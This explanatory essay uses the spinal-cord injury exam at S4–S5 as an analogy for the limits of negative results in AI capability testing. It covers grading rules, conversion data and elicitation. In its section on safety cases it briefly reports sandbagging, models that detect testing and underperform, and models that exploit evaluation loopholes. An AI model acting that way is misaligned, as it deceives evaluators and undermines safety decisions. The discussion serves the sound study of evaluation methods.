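# Can a few test points show that a capability is absent? The spinal "complete injury" exam as a model for testing AI systems

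## The question, and the two kinds of test it compares

The spinal cord is the column of nervous tissue that links the brain to most of the body. When someone injures it, doctors test feeling and movement from the neck down and grade the injury as complete or incomplete. The grade depends on two segments at the lower end of the cord, S4 and S5, which serve the skin and muscle around the anus. The injury is complete if the patient feels nothing there and cannot tighten the muscle at will, even if they can still feel or move other parts of the body below the injury.

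A person with a complete injury may still have feeling in a thigh, move a foot or, occasionally, walk. A clinician asked the committee that maintains the international grading standards about a patient who had considerable strength in both legs but no function at S4–S5. In *Classification challenges of the 2019 revised International Standards for Neurological Classification*, Kirshblum, Read and Rupp (2021) report the committee's answer that the injury is still complete. They acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive, but explain that the standards are meant to classify the level and severity of nerve damage, not to measure what a person can do. They also call such cases uncommon, citing earlier work by Zariffa, Curt and Steeves that found them in 3.2 percent of people graded complete during the first year after injury.

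The word "complete" is part of the trouble. According to the review *Management of Acute Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury*, it traditionally meant no voluntary movement and no conscious sensation below the injury, and doctors narrowed it to S4–S5 because they kept finding patients with patches of preserved function. The old meaning is still in use. StatPearls' *Physiology, Spinal Cord*, a reference article for clinicians, gives the S4–S5 definition but a few paragraphs later describes a complete injury as the loss of all motor and sensory function below the lesion, which is a much broader claim than a loss of function at two segments.

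People who test AI systems can make the same leap. A team gives a system some tasks, the system fails them, and the team reports that the system "cannot" do something. That report claims the system lacks a capability, but the test showed only that it failed on some occasions. The spinal exam at S4–S5 and many AI tests are both sentinel tests, meaning tests at one or a few chosen points whose results people take to represent a much larger range of function. The question here is whether a lack of function at a few points can support such a broad conclusion. Comparing the two fields is an analogy, not an established method.

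### How the cord carries signals

The spinal cord runs from the base of the brain to about the first or second lumbar vertebra, in the small of the back. Its core of gray matter holds nerve cell bodies. The white matter around the core consists of long fibers bundled into tracts, and each tract carries its own kind of signal in one direction. According to StatPearls, the dorsal columns at the back of the cord carry signals about vibration, pressure and limb position upward, and the lateral spinothalamic tract does the same for pain and temperature. The corticospinal tracts carry conscious commands down to the muscles, supplemented by the reticulospinal tract, which starts in the brainstem.

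A knife wound that cuts through one half of the cord shows how separate these lines are. Below the cut, the patient loses movement and the sense of limb position on the same side as the wound, but loses the sense of pain and temperature on the opposite side. This happens because pain fibers cross soon after they enter the cord, while most of the other fibers stay on their own side until they reach the brainstem. In another pattern, which doctors associate with a failing blood supply to the front two-thirds of the cord, the patient loses movement and the sense of pain but can still feel a light touch. An examiner who tested that patient only with a wisp of cotton would miss the loss of pain sense.

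The spinal cord gives off 31 pairs of nerves, and the stretch of cord that gives rise to one pair is called a segment. There are eight cervical segments (C1 to C8, in the neck), twelve thoracic (T1 to T12), five lumbar (L1 to L5), five sacral (S1 to S5) and one coccygeal. Each nerve joins the cord through roots. In the official exam booklet, *International Standards for Neurological Classification of Spinal Cord Injury*, Rupp, Biering-Sørensen and colleagues (2021) define a dermatome as the area of skin served by the sensory fibers in one root, and a myotome as the muscle fibers served by the motor fibers in one root. The navel lies in the T10 dermatome, the thumb in C6 and the outer heel in S1. Most muscles are served by two or more segments, but the exam uses one muscle group to represent one segment, which Rupp and colleagues call a simplification.

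S4–S5 is the lowest level on this map that the exam tests, where "lowest" means last in order along the cord, not closest to the ground in a standing person. L4, L5 and S1, which are higher on the cord, serve the feet. The skin for S4–S5 is a small patch beside the anus, which the exam treats as a single level. The S4–S5 segments sit near the tip of the cord, well above the skin they serve. Their nerve roots travel down inside the spine and leave through the sacrum, the fused bone at the back of the pelvis.

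The exam tests S4–S5 because of this position. A signal between the brain and S4–S5 has to pass nearly every other segment, so it has to cross the injury wherever it is in the cord. If the patient feels a touch there, some fibers still carry signals across the injury. No feeling means that the fibers serving S4–S5 aren't carrying the signal, but it doesn't show whether fibers that join or leave the cord higher up still work.

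### What an AI capability evaluation is

An AI capability evaluation is a test of what a system can do. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the basic form as giving the system an input and applying a rule to its output to measure success. A task is a single problem with a stated criterion of success, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader scores the attempt and may be a piece of code, another AI model or a person. Many current tests concern agents, which are systems that work through a job in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

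An agent asked to book a flight may say at the end that it has made the booking. A careful grader ignores that claim and checks the airline's database for a reservation. Software tasks are graded in a similar way. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, the agent receives a real problem report from a public Python project. Its fix passes only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

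The number of attempts matters a great deal because the same model can produce different output each time. Evaluators use a measure called pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds 2 percent of the time will almost always look incapable after one attempt, but it has about an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about an 87 percent chance in a hundred. A 2 percent success rate is useless to a customer who wants flights booked, but it may be enough for an attacker who can try many times and needs to break into a server only once.

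Testers also always measure a model together with the software around it, as Anthropic points out. This software supplies the instructions, passes the model its tools and returns its results. Getting a system to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, is called elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, concludes that a claim about a capability that does not describe the elicitation is really a claim about one testing configuration.

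### Why people want negative results

Safety testing often aims to show that an AI system lacks a capability. A developer about to release a model would like to show that it cannot help an amateur make a pathogen or take down a power grid, and a government would like to see the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations. In 2025, several companies could not rule out, from their tests before release, that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models would give such help either, but because the companies could not rule it out, they released the models with additional safeguards.

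A negative result matters most in a safety case, a step-by-step argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest such argument is that the system lacks the means to do harm. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) accepts a demonstrable lack of capability as evidence that a model will not, for instance, sabotage its developer's research, provided the argument allows for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and for the chance that later training or new tools will make the model more capable than it was when tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, find that safety cases often also assume that weaker warning signs will appear before a dangerous capability does. If that holds, testers can use the warning signs as sentinels and treat their absence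 as reassurance.

The first of those conditions has become harder to meet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has more than a hundred contributors from companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. Its list of urgent research problems includes designing evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and may perform below its ability.

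### Why a success settles more than a failure

In the flight example, a single run that puts a valid reservation in the database is enough to show that the agent can book a flight, at least under those conditions. If no reservation appears, the agent may be unable to do the job. But it might also have succeeded on the next attempt, or the booking site may have been down, the instructions may have left out the travel date, or the grader may have been checking for the wrong thing.

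Something close to the last of these has happened. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem in a standard test set, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer. The grader marked it as a failure. An audit of a set of command-line tasks found that an instruction to write a script might not specify where to save it, while the automatic checks looked in one particular place, so an agent could follow the instructions correctly and still fail. In Anthropic's experience with leading models, a task that no agent solves in a hundred trials is most often broken, so an evaluator who took these failures as proof of incapacity would often be wrong.

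*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation and not yet a diagnosis, since the cause may be an unlucky output, an ambiguous question or a program that misread the answer. It proposes looking for consistent failure across many items of similar structure. This works well against errors that affect items at random, but it does nothing about a fault that all the items share, such as a missing tool. For example, GPT-4 at first appeared unable to play the video game Minecraft, and more trials in the same setup would have kept failing. *Limitations*, a chapter in CeSIA's AI safety textbook, recounts that GPT-4 played the game after researchers built suitable software around it.

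*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. A failure of performance does not necessarily mean that the competence is missing. Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do but no number of failures sets an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the system's best performance.

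They soften this strong position for one kind of risk, human misuse. A capability matters there only if some human can bring it out, so evaluators who are reliably better at this than any likely attacker could learn something useful from their own failure. They doubt that current evaluators are that good. Failures are still evidence even without a firm upper bound. A hundred failures by skilled testers with good tools should lower anyone's estimate that the capability is there, by an amount that depends on conditions that need to be stated.

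Successes can mislead too. A patient may guess right, or a muscle may tighten by reflex, so the spinal exam has safeguards against false positives. If it is unclear whether the patient can tell the sharp end of a pin from the dull end, Rupp and colleagues suggest requiring eight correct answers out of ten. They put the odds of passing by luck at under 5 percent, though the chance of guessing eight or more correctly is nearer 5.5 percent. In AI testing, Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a pass may reflect a trick. A tester can usually check a suspicious success by inspecting the result, such as a booking or a working program, but a failure leaves much less to inspect.

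### What the spinal exam can contribute

Doctors have long used this sentinel test and recorded the results. The American Spinal Injury Association published its first standards in 1982, building on the older five-grade Frankel scale, and the international society for the field endorsed them in 1992. *Pathophysiology, Classification and Comorbidities after Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury* reports that sacral sparing, meaning any feeling or voluntary contraction preserved at S4–S5, has repeatedly been useful for predicting how patients fare. Registries now hold exam results from the first days after injury into the chronic stage, and the standards committee tests proposed rule changes on those data. Doctors can therefore check how thousands of people with no feeling or voluntary contraction at S4–S5 later fared, and in which cases that finding was misleading.

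AI testing has little to match this. Bengio and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how well risk management works in practice, partly because so few incidents get reported.

A negative result may also discourage people from testing again. The case report *Sensory Information Modulates Voluntary Movement in an Individual* describes a patient whose injury had been graded as complete for both movement and sensation. Its introduction argues that once an injury is labeled motor-complete, clinicians teach patients to work around the paralysis instead of trying to restore function. This claim is sweeping, since it covers all clinical interventions, and it comes from researchers arguing for a position. But if it is even partly right, the label makes it less likely that anyone will discover a mistaken grade. An AI developer who records a capability as absent and stops testing for it is likewise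 less likely to find out if that record is wrong.

The analogy between a spinal cord and an AI system is limited. The cord's anatomy is much the same from one person to the next, and it has a far end, so there is a physical reason to test at S4–S5. Nobody has comparably mapped the routes by which a language model reaches an answer, and a new tool can suddenly add another. Patients also normally try to help the examiner, which can't be assumed of an AI system. Anyone who wants to use a few AI tasks the way the spinal exam uses S4–S5 has to show why those tasks are the right ones and what failing them would rule out.

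## How the spinal exam declares an injury complete

The American Spinal Injury Association (ASIA) maintains the rules for the exam and revises them every few years. The current edition is the *International Standards for Neurological Classification of Spinal Cord Injury (ISNCSCI) 9th Edition* (2026). Examiners record their findings on ASIA's *ISNCSCI Worksheet* (2026), which has the same rule for a complete injury as the 2019 edition. An injury is complete if the patient has no feeling and no voluntary contraction at S4–S5.

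### From the neck down

An examiner can do the whole exam with a safety pin and a wisp of cotton. The sensory part tests light touch and pin prick at 28 points on each side of the body, one for each dermatome from C2, behind the ear, to S4–S5, beside the anus. For light touch, the patient closes their eyes and the examiner strokes the cotton once across no more than a centimeter of skin. For pin prick, the examiner uses both ends of the safety pin and the patient has to tell sharp from dull.

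The patient compares each sensation with the same touch on the face. A score of 2 means it feels the same, 1 means it feels altered, and 0 means the patient feels nothing. Rupp and colleagues add that a patient who feels the pin but cannot tell its sharp end from its dull end also scores 0. Heutehaus, Schuld and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the Examination of Sharp/Dull Discrimination* (2021) that pin prick examines the spinothalamic tract, while light touch examines the tract system that runs up the back of the cord.

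For movement, the examiner tests ten key muscle groups on each side of the body. Five are in the arm, from the elbow flexors (C5) to the muscle that spreads the little finger (T1), and five are in the leg, from the hip flexors (L2) to the calf (S1). The examiner grades strength from 0 (total paralysis) to 5 (normal). A grade of 1 means a contraction the examiner can only see or feel, and 3 means full movement against gravity. The trunk has no key muscles, so between T2 and L1 the examiner presumes that movement is intact as far down as feeling is.

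The four sacral tests are all at the anus:

1. light touch on the skin within a centimeter of its edge, on both sides
2. pin prick at the same two points
3. deep anal pressure, in which the examiner inserts a finger, presses gently on the wall and asks whether the patient feels it
4. voluntary anal contraction, in which the patient tries to squeeze the finger as if holding back a bowel movement

The last two count only if the patient can repeat them. If the muscle tightens only when the patient bears down, the examiner scores the contraction as absent, because it may be a reflex.

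### Six results out of 134

The examiner has now made 112 judgments about feeling on the skin, graded 20 muscle groups and answered two yes-or-no questions about the anus. Six of these 134 results decide whether the injury is complete: light touch left and right, pin prick left and right, deep pressure, and contraction. The injury is complete if all six are absent and incomplete if any one is present, even faintly. *Natural history of neurological improvement*, a study of complete thoracic injuries in three patient registries, states that the distinction "relies solely" on sacral sparing.

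The other 128 results locate the injury and help to separate the scale's four grades below A. In the table, "motor level" means the lowest key muscle with a strength of at least 3 when everything above it is normal.

| Grade | Name | What the examiner finds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Complete | No feeling and no voluntary contraction at S4–S5 |
| B | Sensory incomplete | Feeling at S4–S5, but no voluntary anal contraction and no movement more than three levels below the motor level |
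| C | Motor incomplete | Voluntary anal contraction, or feeling at S4–S5 together with movement more than three levels below the motor level; fewer than half the key muscles below the injury reach strength 3 |
| D | Motor incomplete | As for C, but at least half of those muscles reach strength 3 |
| E | Normal | Every result normal in someone with an earlier documented deficit |

Movement in the legs can raise the grade only if there is sacral sparing. A patient who can move both feet is graded C or D if they feel the examiner's finger, but A if they have no feeling or movement at S4–S5. A few people graded A can walk. The examiner still records the surviving function as the zone of partial preservation, which is the lowest segment on each side with any feeling and the lowest with any movement. *Case Examples Reinforcing Concepts From the 2019 Revision* (Snider, Kirshblum and colleagues,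 2025), a set of worked cases from the standards committee, compares two people with complete injuries at C3. They get the same grade and are distinguished only by the zone of partial preservation, because one has movement as far down as C7 and the other has none below C3.

Grade E has a similar gap, because a person can pass at every tested point and still have spasticity, nerve pain, a poor sense of limb position or weakness in a muscle the exam doesn't test. A companion article, *Classification Questions and Cases* (Snider et al., 2025), therefore recommends treating the injury as incomplete rather than gone when such signs persist.

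### Why doctors moved the line in 1992

The 1982 standards used the Frankel scale, and doctors called an injury complete if they found no feeling or movement more than three levels below it. The examiner had to locate the injury, then count down to the cutoff. If the injury's level shifted by a segment or two between exams, as it often does in the first months, the cutoff shifted too, and a patch of feeling nearby could fall on either side of it. S4–S5, by contrast, stays in the same place wherever the injury is.

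In *Definition of complete spinal cord injury*, Waters, Adkins and Yakura (1991) compared the two rules on the same 445 consecutive patients, whom they examined and followed. The patients entered rehabilitation an average of 23 days after injury. Under the older rule, 23 patients went from complete to incomplete and 6 went from incomplete to complete. Under the sacral rule, 12 went from complete to incomplete and none went the other way. Nerve function usually improves after an injury, so when a patient appears to get worse, one of the two grades may have been wrong.

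Among people with injuries in the neck, those whose status changed under the sacral rule also recovered more muscle strength, an average of 17.9 points compared with 11.7 for those whose status changed under the older rule. Waters and colleagues found no significant difference for people with lower injuries.

The association adopted the sacral rule the following year. Kirshblum, Botticello and colleagues later checked it on 804 people who entered an American registry between 2011 and 2018, grading each person under both the Frankel scale and the sacral rule at admission and a year later. Of those graded incomplete at admission, 9.4 percent were graded complete a year later under the Frankel scale and 2.0 percent under the sacral rule. The gap was widest for people who started in grade B, where the figures were 19.7 and 5.4 percent.

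Both studies are good evidence that the sacral rule is more stable, but a stable rule isn't necessarily accurate. A rule that called every injury complete would be perfectly stable and useless. The strength figures from Waters and colleagues help because they link a change in grade to a change in strength, which matters to patients, but they cover only neck injuries. Neither study tested whether a patient with no function at S4–S5 also has none elsewhere below the injury. The older rule at least bore on that question, since it covered everything from the fourth level down. By moving to S4–S5, doctors got a more stable label that describes less of the body.

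### The anatomical argument

Feeling at S4–S5 proves that some fibers still cross the injury, but a lack of feeling there is weak evidence that other fibers have failed, unless the ones serving S4–S5 are among the last to fail.

*Pathophysiology, Classification and Comorbidities after Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury* attributes sacral sparing to lamination, the layering of fibers within a tract by the part of the body they serve. In the usual textbook picture, the sacral fibers of the spinothalamic and corticospinal tracts lie nearest the outside of the cord. Damage that starts in the gray matter at the center and spreads outward would reach them last. If the sacral fibers have failed, the fibers further in have probably failed too.

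The evidence for this picture is strongest for the spinothalamic tract, because surgeons used to cut into it to relieve severe pain and could observe which parts of the body went numb as the cut deepened. In the corticospinal tract, which carries signals for voluntary movement, tracing studies have found fibers for different parts of the body mixed together, and many anatomists now doubt that the tract is neatly layered. The dorsal columns are orderly, but their sacral fibers lie toward the midline, not on the outer side. The argument also assumes that damage spreads from the center, but a bullet or a bone fragment can come in from the edge.

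Lamination makes it plausible that feeling at S4–S5 outlasts feeling elsewhere, but it gives much less support to the same idea about movement. The case for the sacral rule rests mainly on the patient records. If the lamination account turned out to be wrong, doctors would still have reason to use the rule as a predictor, but less reason to use it to judge the rest of the cord.

### How far to trust the sacral result

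The tests at S4–S5 overlap a good deal. Deep pressure and skin sensation disagreed in about 5 percent of 3,848 exams, so skipping the internal pressure test would have changed the finding about sensation in at most that share. Some patients refuse the internal exam or cannot have it, so researchers have tried pressing on the skin of the S3 segment, over the sitting bone, instead. In 51 people, the two pressure tests agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

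Contraction is a poor test on its own. Schuld and colleagues analyzed exams from a European registry in *The revised zone of partial preservation (ZPP)* (2024), and their results imply that about a third of people with incomplete injuries cannot contract the anal muscle at will. Contraction without any feeling at S4–S5 occurs in only 1.4 percent of motor incomplete injuries, and Snider and colleagues advise examiners who find it to recheck that the squeeze was not a reflex. Nearly all sacral sparing therefore shows up as feeling, which the patient has to report.

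A reported feeling can also mislead. The examiner is testing for pressure sensation carried by the pudendal nerve, but the rectum also has autonomic nerves, which serve the internal organs and join the cord at other levels. A patient may feel the finger through those nerves, and the injury may then be graded incomplete even though nothing from S4–S5 has reached the brain.

Whether a patient shows sensation can depend on the test used. *Spinal Cord Perfusion Pressure Correlates with Anal Sphincter Function* reports threshold tests of rectal sensation in ten patients with recent severe injuries. Six felt something, and four of those six had a grade of A. Either the bedside exam had missed feeling at S4–S5, or the threshold tests stimulated something that the bedside exam does not, such as the autonomic nerves. The study also found that patients squeezed most strongly when the pressure driving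 blood through the cord was about 80 millimeters of mercury, and more weakly above and below that. Ten patients are too few to settle much, but if the finding holds, the same patient could pass or fail the contraction test depending on the pressure at the time.

The examiner then has to apply the rule correctly. In a test by Osunronbi and Sharma, clinicians correctly judged whether an injury was complete or incomplete 83.3 percent of the time, which is low for a rule with six inputs and no arithmetic. In one assessment, training raised the share of correct classifications of all kinds from 49.6 to 91.5 percent. Two groups have built online calculators that work out the grade from the raw scores, which removes errors in applying the rule but not errors made at the bedside.

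The most troubling figure comes from 114 people who still had a grade of B one year after injury, well past the unstable early period. Kirshblum and other researchers found that 31.6 percent of them had a grade of A by the fifth year. Some may really have lost feeling, but a grade of B can depend on one faint sensation, and an examiner who fails to find it again will record a complete injury. The 2.0 percent regression in the 804-person study covers only the first year and includes people with grades C and D, who have more function to lose before they reach A.

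### Missed function and later recovery

Between 20 and 30 percent of people graded A in the first month have an incomplete injury a year later, a change researchers call conversion. About half of those who convert reach B, and the rest reach C or D. The conversion rate depends heavily on when the first exam took place.

| When the patient had a grade of A | Later found incomplete | Length of follow-up |
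|---|---|---|
| Within 4 hours of injury (neck injuries only) | 11 of 14 (79 percent) | about 7 months after injury |
| 4 to 48 hours (neck injuries only) | 33 of 71 (47 percent) | about 7 months after injury |
| Within 30 days | 27.8 percent of 187 | 1 year after injury |
| About 3 months | 13.5 percent | 1 year after injury |
| 1 year | 5.6 percent | 5 years after injury |

These rates should not be read as error rates, because a patient who converts may have been graded correctly the first time. The patient may have had feeling at S4–S5 all along, which the first examiner missed, or may have had none on the day of the exam and regained it later. Early exams can also fall during spinal shock, a temporary shutdown of the cord below an injury, when fibers that will work again a week later carry no signals. The decline down the table fits either explanation, because as time passes patients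 cooperate better with the exam and have less recovery still to come.

A second exam soon after the first helps to distinguish missed function from recovery, since nerves recover little in a few days. Burns and colleagues examined patients within 48 hours of injury and again about a week later. They noted which patients had been hard to examine the first time because of a ventilator, drink or drugs, a head injury, severe pain or psychological disturbance. Among patients with a grade of A, 9.3 percent of the hard-to-examine group had converted by the second exam, compared with 2.6 percent of the others. By one year the figures were 17.4 and 6.7 percent. The difference suggests that the first exam missed some function, but the study had only 53 patients at one year and the gap could easily be due to chance. Other researchers have found that conversion rates barely differ between exams before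 and after 72 hours, so the very high rates in the table may come mostly from exams in the first few hours.

Conversion rates also vary with the level of the injury. In the 187-person group, 34.7 percent of people with neck injuries converted, compared with 16.4 percent of those with injuries from T1 to T9 and 31.5 percent of those with injuries at T10 or below. Examiners do the same sacral tests on everyone, so mistakes in those tests alone are unlikely to produce a twofold difference. Differences in damage explain it better. The upper chest holds the spine rigid, so it takes great force to injure the cord there, and that part of the cord has a poorer blood supply. Much of the conversion is therefore probably real recovery.

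Test results from elsewhere in the body help predict who will convert. Zariffa and colleagues studied people with complete injuries between T10 and T12. Of those whose feeling extended at least three segments below the injury, 52.9 percent converted within 48 weeks, compared with 20.7 percent of the others. For injuries between T6 and T9, the figures were 40 and 7 percent. All these patients had the same grade on the day of the exam, so a doctor who read only the grade would have given them the same outlook, even though the worksheet already recorded how far each patient's feeling extended.

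### What the examiner may leave blank, and what nobody looks for

A cast, a burn or an amputation can make a point impossible to examine. The examiner then writes NT, for "not testable", instead of a zero. If the missing result could affect the grade, the grade becomes ND, for "not determinable". Rupp and colleagues strongly recommend noting the reason.

A missing sacral test result matters only when the other sacral results are all negative. Suppose the examiner cannot do the internal exam. If the patient feels the cotton at S4–S5, the injury is incomplete whatever the internal exam would have found. If the patient feels neither cotton nor pin, the examiner cannot call the injury complete, because deep pressure sensation or voluntary contraction might be present. Missing results elsewhere don't affect this decision. In one of the committee's worked cases, a patient has a thoracic injury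 and an amputated left arm, and the grade is a plain A because the amputation has no bearing on the sacral tests. An AI evaluator who scores a crashed run as a failed task is wrongly treating a missing result as a zero.

The 20 key muscle groups leave out many movements, including turning the hip outward and bending the knee. The standards prompt examiners to look for these only when the patient has feeling at S4–S5 and seems to have no movement well below the injury. This extra search, which AAPM&R's *Neurological Examination and Classification of SCI* dates to the 2011 revision, separates grade B from grade C. In another of the committee's cases, the patient feels deep pressure and can turn the left hip outward, which is enough for a C. If the patient could not feel deep pressure, the injury would be graded complete, and the rules would not prompt the examiner to test the hip. The search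 for remaining movement is therefore least thorough in patients graded complete. This doesn't affect the grade, since hip movement could not change an A, but it makes a worksheet with a grade of A and no recorded leg movement weaker evidence of paralysis than it looks.

The pin-prick standard of eight correct answers out of ten also involves a choice about which error to tolerate. Guessing can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers, and 56 of them have at least eight right (45 with exactly eight, 10 with nine and 1 with ten), which gives the 5.5 percent mentioned earlier. Because one positive result makes an injury incomplete, a patient who guesses on both sides of S4–S5 has about an 11 percent chance of passing on at least one side. Requiring nine out of ten would cut the chance per side to about 1 percent.

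A stricter standard, however, would miss more real feeling. Someone whose damaged nerves let them tell sharp from dull 80 percent of the time already falls short of eight correct answers out of ten in about one attempt in three. If the standard were nine out of ten, they would fall short more than 60 percent of the time. A miss here matters less because the examiner also has the other sacral tests.

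### The shortened exam

A doctor in an emergency department may not have time for the full exam when deciding whether a patient might qualify for a drug trial. In 2020 the committee introduced an expedited version, the E-ISNCSCI, which uses fewer of the same tests to find the level and grade of the injury in as few steps as possible. ASIA's *ISNCSCI Resources* now lists a second version, along with a 2025 paper by Burns and colleagues on developing and validating an algorithm to reduce the number of items.

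A shortened exam can skip points on the arms, trunk and legs once they can no longer affect the level or the grade, but the grading rule requires the sacral tests before an injury can be called complete. If any required point is missing, the examiner cannot total the sensory and motor scores, which doctors use to follow small changes over time. The committee intends the short form for first screening and for follow-up years after the injury, and only for examiners who know the full exam well. A patient who qualifies for a trial on the short form should still have the full exam afterward.

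## Function that survives outside the tested segments

In January 2019 the standards committee asked the association's members for difficult cases and received fifteen. Kirshblum and colleagues published five of them, including the patient with strong legs and no function at S4–S5. That patient's injury is at T12, the lowest thoracic segment, and the clinician wanted to know whether someone who can walk should really be graded A.

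The worksheet records contraction in both calves, the lowest leg muscles the exam tests (S1). Feeling extends on the left down to S2, behind the knee, but stops on the right at T12, in the groin, so this person can move a right leg in which the exam finds no feeling. The committee confirmed the A, reasoning that the grade does not measure function. One faint sensation beside the anus would probably have changed the A to a D, since the committee calls the patient's walking "AIS D-like".

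The committee's figure of 3.2 percent of people with a grade of A comes from Zariffa, Curt and Steeves (2012), *Functional Motor Preservation Below the Level of Injury*. As the title indicates, they were looking for useful movement, so the figure may include people who were never seen walking. The figure also averages over injuries at all levels. If the committee's explanation of the T12 case is right, such patients should be much more common among people injured near the bottom of the cord than among those injured at the neck.

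### When the damage is at the test point

The patient may have injured the nerve roots and not the cord. The roots for the legs and pelvis continue down the spinal canal below the end of the cord, in a loose bundle called the cauda equina. A blow there can destroy some roots and spare others.

The four sacral tests all depend on the lowest few roots. According to Rupp and colleagues, the pudendal nerve carries the commands that tighten the anal muscle through S2 to S4, and the sensation of deep pressure through S4 and S5. Sensation in the skin beside the anus also depends on S4 and S5. If those roots are gone, all four tests come out negative even if the cord above them is undamaged. The key leg muscles use L2 to S1, so they can still work.

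This is a weakness in the anatomical case for testing at S4–S5, since a missing signal may mean only that the last few inches of the nerve pathway are damaged. The missing signal alone doesn't show whether the damage is there or higher up.

Doctors can use a reflex to check whether the test point itself works. Stroking the skin near the anus normally makes the sphincter tighten, through a nerve loop that runs into the sacral cord and straight back out. In a cauda equina injury, the loop is broken and the reflex is missing. If the reflex is present but the patient can't squeeze at will, the local nerves work and the fault lies higher up. An examiner scoring voluntary contraction has to rule out a reflex squeeze as a false positive, even though it is evidence that the test point works.

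This evidence doesn't change the grade. The exam doesn't score reflexes, and Kirshblum and colleagues say that a diagnosis of cauda equina injury would not affect whether the injury counts as complete. The diagnosis can be hard to make because the tip of the cord lies among the same roots. *Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury*, a 2026 review, reports that accidents rarely damage one without the other. The committee raises root damage only as a possibility to consider, and its published case neither confirms nor rules it out.

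### What the zone of partial preservation records

The walking patient's leg movement appears on the worksheet in the zone of partial preservation, which has separate entries for feeling and movement on each side of the body. The zone's purpose has changed twice. In 1982 it marked the segments just below the injury where function could survive without making the injury incomplete. After the 1992 switch to the sacral rule, the committee kept the zone only for people with grade A, which discarded information about everyone else. For a patient who could feel the examiner's finger but couldn't squeeze it, the worksheet had no entry showing how far down movement went.

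Since 2019, examiners have filled in the movement entries for every patient who cannot contract the anal muscle, whatever their grade. They fill in the entry for feeling on each side where the patient has no feeling at S4–S5. The change did not affect the entries for people with a grade of A, but it made it possible to see how much movement people with other grades have when they fail the contraction test.

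Schuld and colleagues applied the new rule to 1,330 exams from 665 people in a European registry, each examined about 12 days and about a year after injury.

| Grade | Exams | Exams with no voluntary anal contraction | Median distance that movement extends below the motor level (right, left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 538 | 538 | 0 and 0 segments |
| B | 131 | 131 | 1 and 1 |
| C | 175 | 97 | 8 and 14 |
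| D | 476 | 47 | 20 and 19.5 |

Grades C and D together include 144 exams out of 651 (22 percent) in which the patient could not contract the anal muscle but could move something more than three segments below the motor level. In the grade D cases, movement typically extended about 20 segments down, which for a neck injury reaches the feet. Anal contraction is therefore a sentinel test that misses a good deal of movement. These patients avoided a grade of A only because they had feeling at S4–S5.

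The figures for grade A are more favorable to the sacral rule. In at least three-quarters of grade A exams, movement extended no more than one segment below the motor level. The mean was about 1.3 segments because a few patients had movement much further down. Feeling usually extended further, with a median of two segments, and it extended five or more in about a quarter of exams. So when a patient has no function at S4–S5, a doctor can be fairly confident that there is little movement below the injury, but less confident that there is little feeling.

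Even the result for movement is partly an artifact. The trunk has no key muscles, so a zero for movement there means that the exam had nothing to test. Well over half of the grade A injuries in this registry were at T1 or below. In another of the committee's cases, the patient has an injury at T6 and feeling on the right side down to T9, but the right-side entry for movement stays at T6. The committee reasons that preserved feeling doesn't show that the muscles at the same level work. That is sensible, but nobody has shown that those muscles don't work.

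### A possible route around the cord

The vagus nerve runs from the brainstem through the neck and chest to the abdomen without entering the spinal cord. If it also carries sensation from the pelvis, a spinal cord injury could not block that sensation, and a test at S4–S5 would not detect it. The nerve would then be a bypass route, a path that lets a function survive without the path the test examines.

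The idea arose from a conflict between patients' reports and their doctors' beliefs. *Sexual Response In Women With Complete Spinal Cord Injury* (Whipple, 1998) recounts that women with complete injuries had described having orgasms. A standard rehabilitation text held that orgasm from genital sensation was impossible for them, and clinicians used the term "phantom orgasm", which a researcher had coined for orgasms in dreams. In two surveys, of 231 and 74 women, about half reported orgasms since their injury. Neither survey recorded whether the injuries were complete, so preserved fibers in the cord could explain the reports.

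Whipple and Komisaruk therefore studied women in the laboratory. They knew of three nerves that carry sensation from the genitals to the spinal cord. The pelvic and pudendal nerves enter the cord at S2 to S4, and the hypogastric nerve enters at T10 to T12. They expected women with injuries below T10 to respond to vaginal or cervical self-stimulation, because the hypogastric nerve joins the cord above the damage. They expected women with higher injuries not to respond.

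Ten women with lower injuries, six with higher ones and five without injuries took part. The prediction about the higher injuries was wrong. In all three groups, it took more to make the women's fingers hurt during stimulation. The fingers are above the injury, so the stimulation must have had some effect on the nervous system there. Two women with injuries at T7 and T8 reported orgasms, as did one with an injury at T11, her first since the injury.

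In *Brain activation during vaginocervical self-stimulation and orgasm in women* (2004), Komisaruk, Whipple and colleagues then looked for the signal in the brain. They scanned five women with injuries at or above T10, four complete and one incomplete, using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nerve activity. They looked for activity in the nucleus tractus solitarii, a small region of the brainstem where the vagus nerve ends. To locate it, they had the women taste something, which activates its upper part, and move a hand, which activates a region next to its lower part. During self-stimulation, the lower part became active in all five women. All five also became less sensitive to pain in their fingers, and three had orgasms. Komisaruk and colleagues concluded that the vagus nerves provide a pathway that bypasses the spinal cord.

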